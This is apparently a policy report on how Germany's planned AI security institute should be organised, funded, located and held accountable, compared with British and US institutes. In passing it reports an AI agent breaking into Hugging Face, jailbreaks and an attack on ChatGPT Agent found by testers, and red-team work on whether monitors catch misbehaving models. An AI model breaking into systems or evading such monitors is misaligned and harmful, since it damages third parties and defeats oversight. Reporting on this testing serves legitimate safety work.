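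A national body can also respond faster than the EU. After an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Digital SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, described Europe's response as silence. Germany's BSI did examine the incident. As a national agency, it did not have to wait for the Commission's powers, which took effect days after the criticism. The criticism is therefore a poor guide to how the AI Office would react now.

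### The case for doing it together

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well. Lawfare describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's staff. If each government recruits from this pool, some institutes will have too few specialists to design a difficult test, and the AI Office will compete with all of them for staff. The British institute, despite its size, needed outside partners to build Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range.

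A joint body could also have more influence over developers. A company risks little by turning down an institute in a small country, but it has much more to lose if the Commission restricts its access to the EU market. The Act applies to developers outside the Union when they place a model on that market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, therefore thinks Europe needs no new law to respond to models such as Mythos, because the Act already covers most of what is necessary.

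ENISA's experience supports this argument to some degree. It was testing Mythos 5 in September, whereas the BSI, from the EU's largest member state, had not run its own tests on any Anthropic model by late October. But Britain, which is outside the EU, had tested the first Mythos model in April, so a European body would need skill as well as a large market.

The Commission's market power has political limits. When Brussels announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A dispute over access to a model could also quickly become a trade dispute. National institutes that obtain models by agreement face less of this risk, although the United States could still cut off their access.

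Small states have the most to gain from pooling resources. An institute with a yearly budget of €75 million would cost Germany about 90 cents per inhabitant a year. It would cost Malta about €130 per inhabitant, and the country would struggle to find 250 suitable employees even if it offered high salaries. Yet Maltese hospitals may use the same software as German ones, and attackers anywhere can reach both.

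The Commission has made the clearest proposal for a common body, an evaluation capacity for 2027. Pour Demain and SaferAI want to strengthen or concentrate the AI Office's supervision, which would serve some of the same purposes without a new institute. France and Germany have promised to increase the expertise available to the AI Office while keeping their own institutes. None of these proposals would replace the national bodies or have every member state build a full one. The practical disagreement is therefore over how much testing to do jointly.

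A common body could be separate from the regulator. The planned evaluation capacity will support the AI Office's enforcement, so developers have the same reason to be careful with it as with the Office. An EU agency without powers over models could rely on voluntary access, as ENISA has done. It might receive models earlier than the Commission could demand them, and the Commission could still compel a company that refused. But ENISA's mandate is cybersecurity, and an agency that also tested for biological weapons or loss of control would need a wider one.

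### What the options would cost

Proposals for the German institute's yearly budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, according to Pralle and colleagues. The higher figure is close to the British institute's £66 million, so it is a reasonable price for a full institute with 250 staff. If all 27 member states founded one, the yearly totals would be:

27 × €75 million = €2.025 billion

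27 × 250 = 6,750 staff

At €60 million each, the institutes would still cost €1.62 billion. The EU could afford even the higher sum, which comes to about €4.50 per inhabitant. Recruiting the 6,750 staff would be much harder, since that is about 47 times the AI Office's whole workforce and nearly 180 times its safety unit.

A state that leaves most testing to others would still need a small team to interpret the results for its government. Suppose that such a team has ten members and costs as much per head as a full institute, €300,000 a year. That is probably too high, since the team would need little computing power. With *F* full institutes and *T* small teams, the yearly totals are:

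Cost in millions of euros = 75*F* + 3*T*

Staff = 250*F* + 10*T*

The table applies these formulas to four arrangements. The assumption for specialisation is that four states run full institutes, each leading on one of Bitkom's four risks, and the other 23 have small teams.

| Arrangement | Full institutes | Small national teams | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | 27 | 0 | 6,750 | €2,025 million |
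| Specialisation | 4 | 23 | 1,230 | €369 million |
| One European body with national teams | 1 | 27 | 520 | €156 million |
| One European body alone | 1 | 0 | 250 | €75 million |

Relying on the European body alone is the cheapest option, but it leaves governments without the classified advice that is the best argument for national institutes. Adding a team in each of the 27 countries slightly more than doubles the cost. Full duplication costs about 13 times as much as the European body and the national teams combined.

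The figures are rough. They ignore the cost of living, which makes a specialist in Sofia cheaper than one in Paris, and one body of the British institute's size might be too small for the Union. Doubling its size would add €75 million and 250 staff, but the combination would still cost far less than specialisation. The totals also don't measure quality. Several institutes can check one another's results, while a mistake in a single body's test could mislead every government at once.

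Developers would also object to full duplication. Each institute that receives an unreleased model is another place from which something could leak. If every institute had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 27 would be:

1 − 0.99^27 ≈ 24%

With four institutes, the risk would be about 4%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of institutes whatever the starting figure. A company with a few days for outside tests before a release would also have no time to support 27 teams, so most institutes would probably have to wait until the model was on the market.

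Specialisation avoids most of this duplication and lets each institute build expertise. It partly fits the existing institutes, since the BSI has expertise in cybersecurity and LNE in measurement. But the risks overlap. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would concern both the institute for cybersecurity and the one for loss of control, and both would need access to the model. The other member states would also depend on each lead institute's access to models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, only Britain lost the chance to run its own test. Under specialisation, a similar refusal to the lead institute for biology could leave every member state without an assessment of the model's biological risks.

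The lead institutes would also have to be free to share their findings. A developer that gives Germany access to a model would have to agree in advance that Estonia and Portugal may see the results, and each government would have to trust the others to keep them secret. The Franco-German agreement of July 2026 does not provide for this. Until states agree on how to share results, a government that gives up its own tests to specialise cannot be sure of seeing what its partners find.

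## Staff, money and legal form

AISI Deutschland has to hire some people who can test a frontier model, no matter how much testing Germany leaves to its partners. The companies that build such models can pay these people far more than a German authority normally does.

### What the specialists earn

The British institute prints salaries in its job advertisements. The AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*, an advertisement of September 2026, offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year to researchers who test whether AI companies' monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The pay consists of a base salary and a technical allowance:

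| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up about 40% to 50% of the total and accounts for the whole difference between levels 6 and 7. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension. These jobs fall outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff because they require rare expertise, but their holders still work for the civil service. Another advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, offers £85,000 to £135,000. In July, a post in the defence and security programme of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute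 for AI and data science, carried a salary of only £54,612 to £58,482.

Cost estimates for Germany's law implementing the AI Act give an idea of what a public post costs. A bill published by the Bundestag puts the BNetzA's yearly staff costs for its new tasks at €3,678,000 for 33.2 posts, or about €111,000 each. Of these posts, 23 belong to the higher service, the career track for graduates. The BSI needs 13 posts, 11 of them in the higher service, at about €1.5 million, or roughly €116,000 each, according to Bundestag printed paper 21/6408. These are costs to the state, so the employees earn less.

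Bitkom's conversion of the British budget implies a rate of about €1.15 to the pound. At that rate, and including the pension contribution, a British researcher costs between €114,000 and €125,000 at level 4, the second-lowest of five levels, and about €192,000 at level 7. The average German post costs about as much as a British researcher at level 4. The comparison is rough because the British figures leave out other employer contributions and the German averages include some junior staff.

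The laboratories' pay is harder to state as a single figure because it often includes shares whose value depends on the company's success. Besides salary, the British institute advertises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, the chance to publish, and research without pressure to deliver a product. Bitkom likewise expects a German institute's mission, speed of work and technical quality to attract more people than its pay, though it still wants salaries above the collective scale. But AISI Deutschland has no known access to unreleased models and no record of published tests, so at first it will have less to offer besides money than the British institute.

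### The rules on pay and yearly budgets

A federal authority pays its employees under a collective agreement, which assigns each job to a pay group based on its duties and required qualifications. Pay rises in steps with experience. A separate statute sets the pay of civil servants. This system is predictable and makes favouritism difficult, but it is poorly suited to hiring a 26-year-old who never finished a degree and is unusually good at getting past a model's safeguards. The British advertisement is aimed at such candidates. The institute welcomes a computer science degree or a conference paper as evidence of ability but requires neither.

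A body outside the administration that is not bound by the collective agreement can still be subject to the *Besserstellungsverbot*, or ban on preferential treatment. Organisations that depend on federal funding may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. The ban prevents a ministry from getting round its own pay scale by founding a company and giving it a grant.

A rule in the 2024 budget act exempts certain research bodies from the ban, according to a checklist from DLR, the aerospace centre, which also administers research grants for ministries. Others can submit documents showing compelling reasons for an exception. The ban has also covered non-profit institutes that receive a lot of federal project funding, according to the German government's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes*, a bill to amend the law on the freedom of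 research institutions. The government argued in the bill that German research needs attractive employment conditions however it is funded.

The ban could also affect the umbrella structure that Kevin Baum of CERTAIN proposed, because specialists would presumably stay with their current employers, and the ban may apply to some of those employers.

The third difficulty is that parliament grants money for one year at a time, and whatever an authority has not spent by the end of December generally lapses. AI companies release models on their own schedules. If a developer postpones a release from November to February, the institute may lose the money it had set aside for the test and have to find it again in the next year's budget. Pralle and colleagues point out that research priorities in this field can change within months, if not weeks.

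### SPRIND as the model

In March 2025, Fox and Leicht recommended setting up the institute as a GmbH (a limited company) owned solely by the federal government, rather than as a traditional public authority or part of a university. Bitkom also favours this form, as do Pralle and colleagues. Lawyers call it formal privatisation, because the state keeps the task and changes only the organisation that carries it out.

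Fox and Leicht cite SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, as their model, as do Pralle and colleagues. The agency pays for risky projects that could transform a market or solve a major social problem. The federal government founded it in Leipzig in December 2019 to close a gap in research funding, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023). SPRIND was a limited company (GmbH) from the beginning, but that legal form did not give it enough freedom, so parliament granted it special freedoms four years later through the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023).

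Section 5 of the Act lets SPRIND pay its employees and managers more than comparable federal employees where compelling reasons exist. The important change is that SPRIND makes this decision itself. Pralle and colleagues explain that the legislature wanted contract negotiations in highly competitive fields to end quickly and with a binding result. A candidate with an offer from a laboratory is unlikely to wait while a ministry examines an application for an exception.

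Section 3(2) deals with the calendar. It allows the federal budget to place up to 30% of certain SPRIND funds under self-management, which means that the company can keep unspent money for later years. Applied to a yearly budget of €75 million, this would be:

0.30 × €75 million = €22.5 million

That is the most AISI Deutschland could carry over under a similar rule. Pralle and colleagues describe the 30% as a share of SPRIND's annual federal allocation, but the Act applies it only to the money for promoting breakthrough innovations. If a law for the institute likewise applied the limit only to its money for tests and research, and that money came to €40 million, the institute could carry over at most €12 million.

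Rafael Laguna, then head of SPRIND, welcomed this flexibility as urgently needed in a statement the Bundestag published during the debate on the bill. He knew the problem at first hand, but he was also asking for more freedom for his own company. The Act required the research ministry to evaluate SPRIND's funding work by the end of 2024 and provided for a second evaluation, of the ministry's supervision, by 31 January 2026. Those findings would be a good starting point for anyone drafting a similar law for AISI Deutschland.

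SPRIND mainly funds other people's projects, whereas the institute would run its own tests. Salaries would probably take a larger share of the institute's budget, so the rule on pay would matter more to it than to SPRIND.

### What the company form leaves open

Setting up an institute as a company may not by itself free it from ministry control over pay. Under the law in force in 2025, Germany's federal motorway company, Die Autobahn GmbH, needed the transport ministry's consent to employ anyone above the highest pay group of its collective agreement, and the finance ministry also had a say. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Fernstraßen-Überleitungsgesetzes* (2025) describes this rule and was meant to amend it. Under a similar rule, an AI institute would have to involve two ministries to hire a specialist above that pay level.

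The options compare as follows:

| Question | Ordinary federal authority | GmbH without a special law | GmbH with a law like SPRIND's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the public-sector collective agreement apply? | Yes | Not in the same way | Not in the same way |
| Can it pay more than federal employees earn? | Only as far as the pay rules allow | Only with an exception from the ban, if it depends on federal funding | Yes, for compelling reasons that it judges itself |
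| Can it keep unspent money? | Only if the budget provides for it | Only if the budget provides for it | Up to 30% of certain funds, if the budget provides for it |
| Can it see classified material? | Yes, under the state's secrecy rules | Needs a legal basis, according to Bitkom | Only if the law adds this; SPRIND's does not |

The last row is a serious matter for a body that is supposed to advise ministers on national security. Bitkom wants the cabinet to found the company soon, with a law to follow that would create the pay exemption and, in the medium term, open access to classified material. KIRA's entry in the lobby register contains the same three elements. Until such a law passed, the institute would exist but could not pay its specialists above the federal level and, on Bitkom's reading, could not show them secret reports.

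The company form in principle limits the federal government's financial losses. Section 8 of the SPRIND Act also obliges SPRIND to cover third parties' claims against the federal government for damage that SPRIND causes intentionally or negligently in its funding work. Such claims are presumably rare for an agency that awards grants, but an institute that tests hacking agents runs a greater risk, as the British incident of July 2026 showed. A company that depends on yearly grants could hardly pay for the damage if a test caused a major outage at a hospital.

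### The case for a public-law body

Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law structure, such as a new federal authority or an institution with its own legal personality and statute, could provide the same freedoms. The main German proposals contain no argument for such a structure, but the case for one is stronger than that omission suggests.

The British institute is the best argument that a German one need not be a company. Fox and Leicht want Germany to follow the British example, as does Bitkom, but the British institute is part of a government department. It can still pay up to £145,000 because the government approved a large technical allowance. Germany would have to copy the permission to pay specialists more, which parliament could also give to an authority. Parliament could also let an authority carry unspent money over, since the Federal Budget Code ties self-management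 to the budget, not to the company form.

A public-law body could also handle classified material from the start, and engineers could move to it from the BSI and the BNetzA without leaving the federal service. A GmbH would face a legal hurdle, because under the Budget Code the federal government may found a company only if no other means would achieve its purpose better and more economically.

A GmbH could be founded more quickly than an independent authority, because a cabinet decision would be enough, whereas the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires a federal statute for a new authority. But the company would also need a statute before it could pay competitive salaries, which reduces this advantage. A stronger argument for the GmbH is that its exemption from general pay rules may be easier to preserve. Exempting one authority would create envy at all the others, and finance officials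 might weaken the exemption year by year. A company with its own law is more separate from the general pay system, and SPRIND's law provides a tested text to copy. This is a good practical reason to prefer the GmbH, but it would not justify founding the company first and leaving the law for later.

### Sixty or seventy-five million euros

The two budget proposals differ largely because each copied the British figure at the time. Fox and Leicht took their €60 million a year from what Britain expected to spend when they wrote in early 2025. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million in total for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, and converts the current British budget to just over €76 million. Neither proposal calculates its figure from a list of planned tests.

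Over *n* years, for *n* of two or more, the totals in millions of euros are:

Fox and Leicht: 60*n*

Bitkom's minimum: 100 + 75(*n* − 2) = 75*n* − 50

Bitkom's plan totals €100 million after two years, compared with €120 million for the other plan. Bitkom's total becomes the larger one in the fourth year, and after five years it is €325 million, compared with €300 million. Bitkom's slower start is sensible because a new institute can't spend a full budget before it has staff.

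The difference matters more once the institute is complete. The BNetzA's estimate for its AI Act tasks covers pay, €1,137,000 in direct material costs and €1,416,000 in overheads, for a total of about €188,000 per post. An institute with 250 such posts would cost about €47 million a year. If it paid 100 of its specialists as much as the British institute pays at level 7, it would need about €8 million more. A budget of €75 million would then leave about €20 million for computing power and other testing costs, but one of €60 million would leave only €5 million.

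These numbers are illustrative, and the institute could choose to have fewer staff. Still, competitive pay seems affordable under either proposal, and the greater obstacle seems to be the lack of legal permission to offer it. Computing power should be planned for separately, because the British institute has preferential access to public supercomputers and its budget therefore buys more than the same sum would in Germany without a similar arrangement. The British government has since promised its institute a further £120 million, so a German budget modelled on the old figure would no longer match the British one.

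### Releasing money only for top staff

Bitkom adds that the government should release the money in stages, strictly in line with the institute's success in hiring people of high technical and scientific reputation. It wants the first recruit to be a technical head of international standing, who would then choose a founding team. It cites Britain, where the government began by assembling a group of leading researchers in eleven weeks, and the prime minister personally helped to recruit them.

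The condition guards against rushed hiring, a common failure in new public bodies. A body with 250 funded posts is under pressure to fill them before the year ends, and mediocre early appointments can deter better candidates for years. The condition also gives the finance ministry a reason to agree to a large sum, since the money stays in the budget if the posts aren't filled.

But a good candidate will ask about the budget before signing. If the money for colleagues and computers depends on the next few appointments, the first person to join takes the greatest risk. The government could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the technical head a fixed sum for staff and computing power on the day of the appointment, and making only later funding conditional.

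Someone would also have to decide who counts as top staff, and a ministry without its own experts would probably look at publications and famous employers. Those criteria are reasonable for choosing a head of research, but they are poor for finding an engineer who can keep a cyber range running or a biologist who can tell whether a plausible laboratory plan would work.

Staged release also fits badly with yearly budgets. Suppose parliament grants €50 million for the first year, but the institute spends only half because hiring is slow. Under ordinary rules, it could lose the remaining €25 million, even though it had followed Bitkom's advice to wait for the right people. If up to 30% of the whole grant were under self-management, the institute could keep €15 million of that, and the other €10 million would lapse unless the budget made further provision.

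This is still a discussion among outsiders. According to the Bundestag, the German government had no concrete plans in October for the institute's long-term staff or funding.

### Berlin, Saarbrücken and the second phase

The choice of city affects whom the institute can hire and how easily its staff can advise the government. On 28 August 2026, three days before the formal announcement, a Politico newsletter reported that the institute would go to Berlin (*Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an*, 2026). According to Pralle and colleagues, the digital ministry, the interior ministry and the Chancellery took part in the decision and reportedly wanted the institute close to the government's work.

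Being close to the government helps an institute advise it. If a new model turns out to be dangerous, officials may need to read classified material together within hours. The government used a similar argument when it moved the headquarters of the foreign intelligence service, the BND, from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin. Berlin also has one of Germany's largest groups of AI companies, and Pralle and colleagues think recruiting may be easier there than in the other cities.

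Saarbrücken ran the most determined campaign to host the institute. The BSI and the BNetzA each have a branch office there, and the city has researchers at Saarland University, DFKI, CISPA and two Max Planck institutes. Saarland's minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help that could include paying the institute's rent for a time. Several research institutions supported the bid in a letter, and the opposition CDU group in the state parliament also backed it.

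The research institutions are a stronger argument for Saarbrücken than the rent, which would be a small part of a budget spent mostly on people and computers. An evaluator there could work with specialists in AI and security without them having to change employers. But the institute would compete with DFKI and CISPA for graduates, and a foreign researcher's partner may have more trouble finding work there than in Berlin.

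Bavaria campaigned for the institute to be in Munich. According to Wählisch, Munich has technology companies and a large research community, while Darmstadt has expertise in engineering and cybersecurity. Individual members of the Bundestag spoke up for Darmstadt and for Dresden. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to the BSI's headquarters. That would have suited the first phase but tied the institute more closely to an authority it is supposed to be distinct from.

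Regional policy also affects the choice of location. Germany deliberately spreads federal bodies across the country, and Saarland presents its bid as part of its shift from old industry to technology. Pralle and colleagues accept supporting the regions as a legitimate aim but separate it from the question of where the institute would work best. They prefer Berlin for the second phase too.

Their argument is more convincing for the advisers than for the testers. Someone who briefs the Chancellery every week should be nearby, but an engineer can test a model on a remote server from any secure office. SPRIND, the model for the proposed company, is based in Leipzig. The British institute has its main office in London but lets staff use government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol if their job allows it. AISI Deutschland could keep its leadership and advisers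 in Berlin and do some testing at the BSI's existing office in Saarbrücken. But with only a few dozen staff, a second site could separate people who need to work together every day.

The government has chosen Berlin only for the first phase and has not said whether the larger institute will stay there, move, or open a second site. Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred one decision for the whole institute, based only on substantive criteria, and that the state would try again in the second phase. A single decision would have been better for recruitment, because specialists who move to Berlin for a job at the institute cannot be sure that the job will stay there.

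## Independence from government and the measure of success

Even if AISI Deutschland were set up as a company and offered competitive pay, a minister could still decide what it studies or withhold a report. Independence from government can mean freedom to choose research, freedom to publish it, or protection for the budget and the people in charge. An institute can have one of these without the others. For example, it may have a secure budget but still need permission to publish.

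### What each freedom needs in law

An institute can choose its own research only if the law sets its general task and leaves the choice of models and tests to its head. Ministers could still set priorities through written, published instructions. The institute also needs the right to publish findings without a minister's approval, with narrow exceptions for state and company secrets. The law should set a deadline for objections, because a ministry could otherwise suppress a report by never finishing its review. To protect its budget and leadership, the institute needs funding for several years, a fixed term for its head and a short list of grounds for dismissal.

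None of the three national institutes is known to have these protections:

| Freedom | UK AISI | INESIA | AISI Deutschland |
|---|---|---|---|
| To choose research | No legal protection; a minister has instructed it on what to test | Two government offices steer it | Undecided; its two host agencies work under ministries |
| To publish | No known legal right, but it publishes often | Probably depends on each member's own rules | Undecided |
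| Budget and leadership | Large budget, but no protection in statute | No budget or legal identity of its own to protect | Undecided |

In January 2025 the British government promised to put its institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government said it aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the law might have done little to protect the institute from ministers. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the institute still had no statutory power.

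The institute has no statute of its own, so the prime minister can move it between departments at any time. Andy Burnham moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service, so the department that wants officials to use more AI now also oversees the institute that looks for its dangers. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

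The institute has had at least three directors in about two years. Oliver Ilott was director when he and Jade Leung looked back on the institute's beginnings in *Our First Year*. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025 and Henry de Zoete by September 2026. There is no evidence that ministers forced anyone out, but no fixed term would have prevented them from doing so. Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Combining these roles gives researchers a direct route to the prime minister but makes it harder for them to publish something the prime minister would dislike. Leung gave up both full-time roles in September 2026 for personal reasons. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*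 (2026).

In Germany, the company form that Bitkom and others recommend would not guarantee independence either. The owner of a GmbH can normally give its managing director instructions, so a federally owned GmbH would need a clause restricting that right. The Greens' motion calls for an independent testing body, but the Bundestag's summary does not specify which of these freedoms the party wants.

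### What the British institute publishes

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British body was then called, announced that it would publish "a select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. The reasons for this policy are clear, but outsiders cannot tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

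The institute has since published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic, and an account of the July 2026 testing incident that embarrassed the institute itself. Publishing a finding that contradicts government policy would be a harder test of its independence.

In a letter to Prime Minister Burnham dated 29 November 2026, the institute warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read passages to members of parliament the next day, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that he asked the institute to publish the letter. The letter did not test the institute's independence, because it supported his call for international rules on AI. If it had undermined his policy, no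 known law would have entitled the institute to publish it against his wishes.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The British government announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. DSIT said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

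The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. But its early work also covered bias. The institute tested whether a language model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' occupations. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less so. It usually advised the less affluent teenager to become a historian. In 2024, the institute was still planning to expand its research on AI's effects on society.

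Much of that wider research survived the change. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, and new joint research with Google DeepMind on subjects including AI's economic effects. AISI reported that by February 2026 a programme for alignment research, which seeks to make AI systems act as people intend, had £27 million and its first 60 projects. The staff also kept growing. The clearest loss was therefore the work on bias, which Kyle assigned to other programmes in his ministry.

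Critics saw a larger retreat. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing and accused the government of downgrading its standards. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research organisation, objected to the turn towards defence because the most advanced models have security weaknesses of their own. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the new name alongside a deal the government announced at the same time, under which Anthropic would help improve public services. A government that wants a company's help has a reason not to embarrass it, although the institute's later reports on Anthropic's models show no obvious leniency.

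### From "Safety" to "Standards and Innovation" in America

The US Department of Commerce announced the change to the American institute on 3 June 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became industry's main contact in government for testing. It was also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, assess international competition in AI, and look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models.

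Two of CAISI's new tasks are openly political. The US Department of Commerce wants it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These tasks require the centre to take a side in disputes that its own measurements might inform.

But the centre stayed within the standards agency NIST (2025) and continued to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements. The announcement contained nothing about staff cuts or new posts. The centre also found a way to attack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf, by combining several weaknesses. OpenAI reports that it fixed them within one business day.

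Carvao (2025) sees the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents the new name as a continuation of the core mission with support from both parties. The mission has changed as Carvao says, but MacKenzie is right about the continuity in much of the testing.

### Political capture or democratic control

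Those who argue that politicians captured these institutes say that a change of government or minister was enough to change their purpose. In a letter dated ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that he had "instructed" the British institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He also claimed that the new focus matched public expectations, but cited no evidence. Specialists who joined to study bias had no legal means of keeping it as a research subject.

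Defenders can answer that elected governments should set the priorities of a public body. Researchers have no better claim than ministers to decide whether taxpayers should fund work on biased career advice or on biological weapons, and voters can remove ministers. Wählisch accepts that politics belongs in decisions about public priorities and acceptable risks, but not in scientific findings.

A Commons committee called for a similar division of roles in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

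By that standard, the British change was mostly a legitimate choice of subjects, though dropping the bias work may have been unwise. No evidence has emerged that either government made its institute alter a result. The American mission is more worrying because the choice of subjects can mislead. If a centre looks for deliberate backdoors only in adversaries' models, the public may get a false picture of American models even if every finding is correct. Kyle's instruction to test models from any country avoids that problem.

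Elected politicians could still make these choices if the institute had legal protection. Parliament could amend the institute's statute, but only openly and after a debate, whereas a minister can change an unprotected unit with a press release.

### Counting tests and papers

Institutes usually report what they have done. The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and more than 30 in total by December 2025, according to Beaumont. If both figures use the same method, the pace hardly rose in the second year, when the institute had more staff but ran much more demanding tests. The count gives a two-hour check the same weight as a five-month project.

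A large number of discovered flaws is also hard to interpret. Beaumont reports that a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. A single repair might fix thousands of them, but one remaining vulnerability could be enough for a serious attack.

Wählisch would instead ask whether an evaluation led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident, improved the defences of critical infrastructure, or produced tools that others adopted. These measures are better because they measure what others did with the institute's work, but they are much harder to apply.

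### Altered models

The evidence is strongest for changes to models, or at least to the safeguards around them. The British institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says that findings from the British and American institutes helped it strengthen its protection against misuse. Companies improve their reputations with such statements, but they also have to admit that their safeguards had weaknesses.

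It is much less clear what would have happened without the institutes. Developers employ their own testers and hire outside ones, who might have found the same vulnerabilities soon afterwards. It is also unclear whether the institute's work explains why universal jailbreaks took longer to find, because DSIT gives no figure for comparable models that the institute did not examine.

A developer and an institute could learn more by comparing their lists of flaws. Before the test, the developer would deposit a sealed list of the flaws it already knew. If it had found *a* flaws, the institute found *b*, and *m* were on both lists, the institute's own contribution would be *b* − *m*. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws:

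*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the developer knew of 60 flaws and the institute found 40, of which 30 were on the developer's list. The institute added 10 new flaws, so together the two teams know of 70. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

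### Prevented incidents and better defences

A prevented incident usually leaves no public trace. The institute has run exercises and briefings to prepare government departments for new AI abilities. In late November 2026, attackers, probably using AI, struck the Department for Work and Pensions. The government said it had been prepared and had taken services offline as a precaution. It had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen, and benefit payments continued. The exercises may have helped, but no public account links them to the response.

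The number of attacks would not show whether the institute was succeeding. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. That rise could make the institute look like a failure, but attacks might have risen even faster without its warnings.

Improvements in defences should be easier to measure. After the institute's Zero Energy test, the NCSC told organisations to close security holes within hours. Officials could record how long hospitals and power companies took to close them before and after the advice, and compare those that received it early with those that received it later. Without that comparison, officials might credit the advice for a faster response caused by fear after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

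The institute's advice has at least reached the head of government. Burnham quoted its letter at the hearing where he announced a new cabinet committee on AI. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, while his officials were investigating the attack, so the letter was only one possible influence on that decision.

### Tools that others use

Tool adoption is the easiest of Wählisch's measures to check. The British institute publishes software for building and running evaluations, including Inspect and ControlArena, and Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use it. Outsiders can see the code and look for it in published research.

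Wide use of the same testing methods does not prove that AI has become safer, but it could make tests easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes use different methods, according to Raconteur.

### Audits and parliamentary reviews

Parliament has mostly examined the institute's powers and access, not its effect. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. The committee report of November 2026 praised the institute's expertise but listed its lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

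Even MPs can find it difficult to get evidence from the institute. In September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his committee, and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. An institute with more freedom from ministers would need to answer to parliament more readily.

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament, does not appear to have published a study of the institute. Its *Science and innovation* page lists an audit of the science ministry's accounts for 2025–26, when the institute was still part of the ministry. But a financial audit checks whether accounts are correct, and cannot show whether £66 million a year has made anyone safer.

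Wählisch suggests that institutes publish combined figures and anonymised cases when the details must stay secret. Auditors with security clearance could check these against the confidential files, including cases in which a company ignored a warning. They would also need records from before the institute intervened, which are hard to reconstruct years later. AISI Deutschland has not published any evaluations so far, so it could still start keeping such records with its first test.
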